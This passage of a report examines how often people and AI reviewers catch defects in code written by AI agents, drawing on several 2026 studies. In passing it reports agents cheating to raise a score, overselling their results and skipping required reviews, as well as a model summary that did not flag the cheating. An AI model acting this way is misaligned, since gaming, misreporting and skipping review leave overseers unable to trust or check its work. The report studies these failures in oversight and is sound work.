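Reviewers were also much more likely to miss cheating when nobody had told them to look for it. In one case, several agents had worked separately to raise a score, and Greenblatt asked another model to describe and merge their approaches. One agent had openly cheated. The model's summary gave enough detail for a careful reader to notice, but did not flag the cheating, and Greenblatt wasted time refining the merged result. When he asked about cheating, the model identified it at once. As with the 111 accepted patches, the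 reviewer had the information but did not act on it.

Specific instructions probably help, but only against kinds of gaming that someone has anticipated. Greenblatt still found reviewers useful. They assessed fairly simple work reasonably well when he told them to be critical and not to trust the agent's descriptions, and they often told an agent that it was greatly overselling its results.

Greenblatt's agents were not trying to plant a defect, but Shen and colleagues cite an experiment that used security patches designed to deceive (Trad and colleagues, 2026). A model judge in that experiment was right only 55.4 percent of the time.

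### How often people review agents' work

The share of defects that reviewers catch depends on how many changes they review and how many of the defects in those changes they notice. If people review 80 percent of an agent's changes and notice half of the defects in those, they catch 40 percent of all defects. Public project records mostly show whether a review took place, and even this is hard to measure. An agent can also skip a required review, as some did in the Transluce sessions.

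In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61.4 percent had no recorded review, and only 15.9 percent showed any human involvement. Much of this reflects the projects themselves rather than neglect of agents' work. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, humans visibly took part in 30.1 percent of the agents' pull requests and 30.8 percent of the human ones.

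Duma and colleagues could see only comments, so they would miss a review by a maintainer who studied a change and merged it without commenting, and would count someone who wrote "lgtm" ("looks good to me") without reading the code as a reviewer. In projects with both human and agent authors, 25.9 percent of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 1.6 percent on humans' pull requests. Telling an agent to fix a failed check is useful, but it doesn't show that anyone examined the code.

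*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports much higher review rates than Duma and colleagues found. It covers merged pull requests from 224 organisations with AI projects, up to June 2026. About 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. A formal review can be a bare approval with no comment, which may partly explain the gap between the two studies.

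The 8.1-point gap disappears when every contributor has equal weight, so a few prolific contributors probably cause it. For example, suppose nine developers each submit 10 AI-written changes and colleagues review 80 percent of them, while a tenth submits 110 and colleagues review 60 percent. The rate across all changes is 69 percent, but the average across developers is 78 percent. The lower rate would then reflect one developer's habits more than how teams treat AI-written code.

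Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. The human review rate for these accounts fell below 30 percent. It was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before coding agents were common, so high volume seems to reduce review even without agents.

Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36 percent of its early 2024 level on pull requests that used AI and 46 percent on the others. Bodkin and colleagues see this as a sign of declining attention. However, regular contributors were also submitting more code, with a median increase of 183 percent. A reviewer who wrote as many comments as before on 2.83 times as much code would leave 35 percent as many per line. Reviewers may therefore be putting in as much effort as before, but over more code.

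More discussion doesn't necessarily mean closer scrutiny. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. Conversations started by human reviewers had 11.8 percent more rounds when they were about agents' code than when they were about human code. But the reviewers' opening comments led directly to a related change in only 17.5 percent of the conversations about agents' code, compared with 47.6 percent for human code. One conversation ran to 16 turns after an agent offered to open a separate pull request and then said it couldn't.

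Reviewers may spend their time on the changes that look most worthwhile. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said they did not reject AI-written pull requests outright. They wanted a limited scope, an explanation that fitted the project, evidence beyond passing automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. Rahman and colleagues point out that a change can come with a polished description and generated tests and still leave a reviewer unsure about unusual cases. An agent can produce a description and tests more easily than it can provide a person responsible for the code.

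### When AI reviews AI

AI systems also review AI-written changes, though the public record shows this for only a minority of them. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests and found an AI review on 248,641 of them, or 8.8 percent. In 208,145 of those cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the change, as when GitHub's Copilot reviews its own pull request. The real share could be higher or lower, because they could count only agents that leave a recognisable signature.

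Comment counts don't suggest that AI products go easy on their own work when they review it. Three of the four products that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could compare left 58 to 65 percent more comments on their own pull requests than on those of other products, and the fourth left about the same number on both. But a few pull requests with many comments accounted for most of the difference, and the two groups may have contained different kinds of changes. The figures also don't show whether a model overlooks its own mistakes, because the same product can run different models and a review with many comments can still miss the most important defect.

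Developers' responses to the comments are somewhat better evidence. Zhong and colleagues found that 85 to 87 percent of conversations started by an AI reviewer ended after its first comment. Developers adopted 16.6 percent of the code edits suggested by AI reviewers and 56.5 percent of those suggested by human reviewers. But the AI reviewers made far more suggestions, so the numbers of adopted edits were almost equal, at about 14,600 and 14,500.

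Of the suggestions that a language model had classified as fixing a defect, developers adopted far more from AI reviewers (about 5,500 of 33,019) than from human reviewers (about 330 of 616). Some of those 5,500 edits presumably removed real bugs. The comparison undercounts the bugs people found, because human reviewers often report a bug by asking a question or describing it, without supplying the replacement code.
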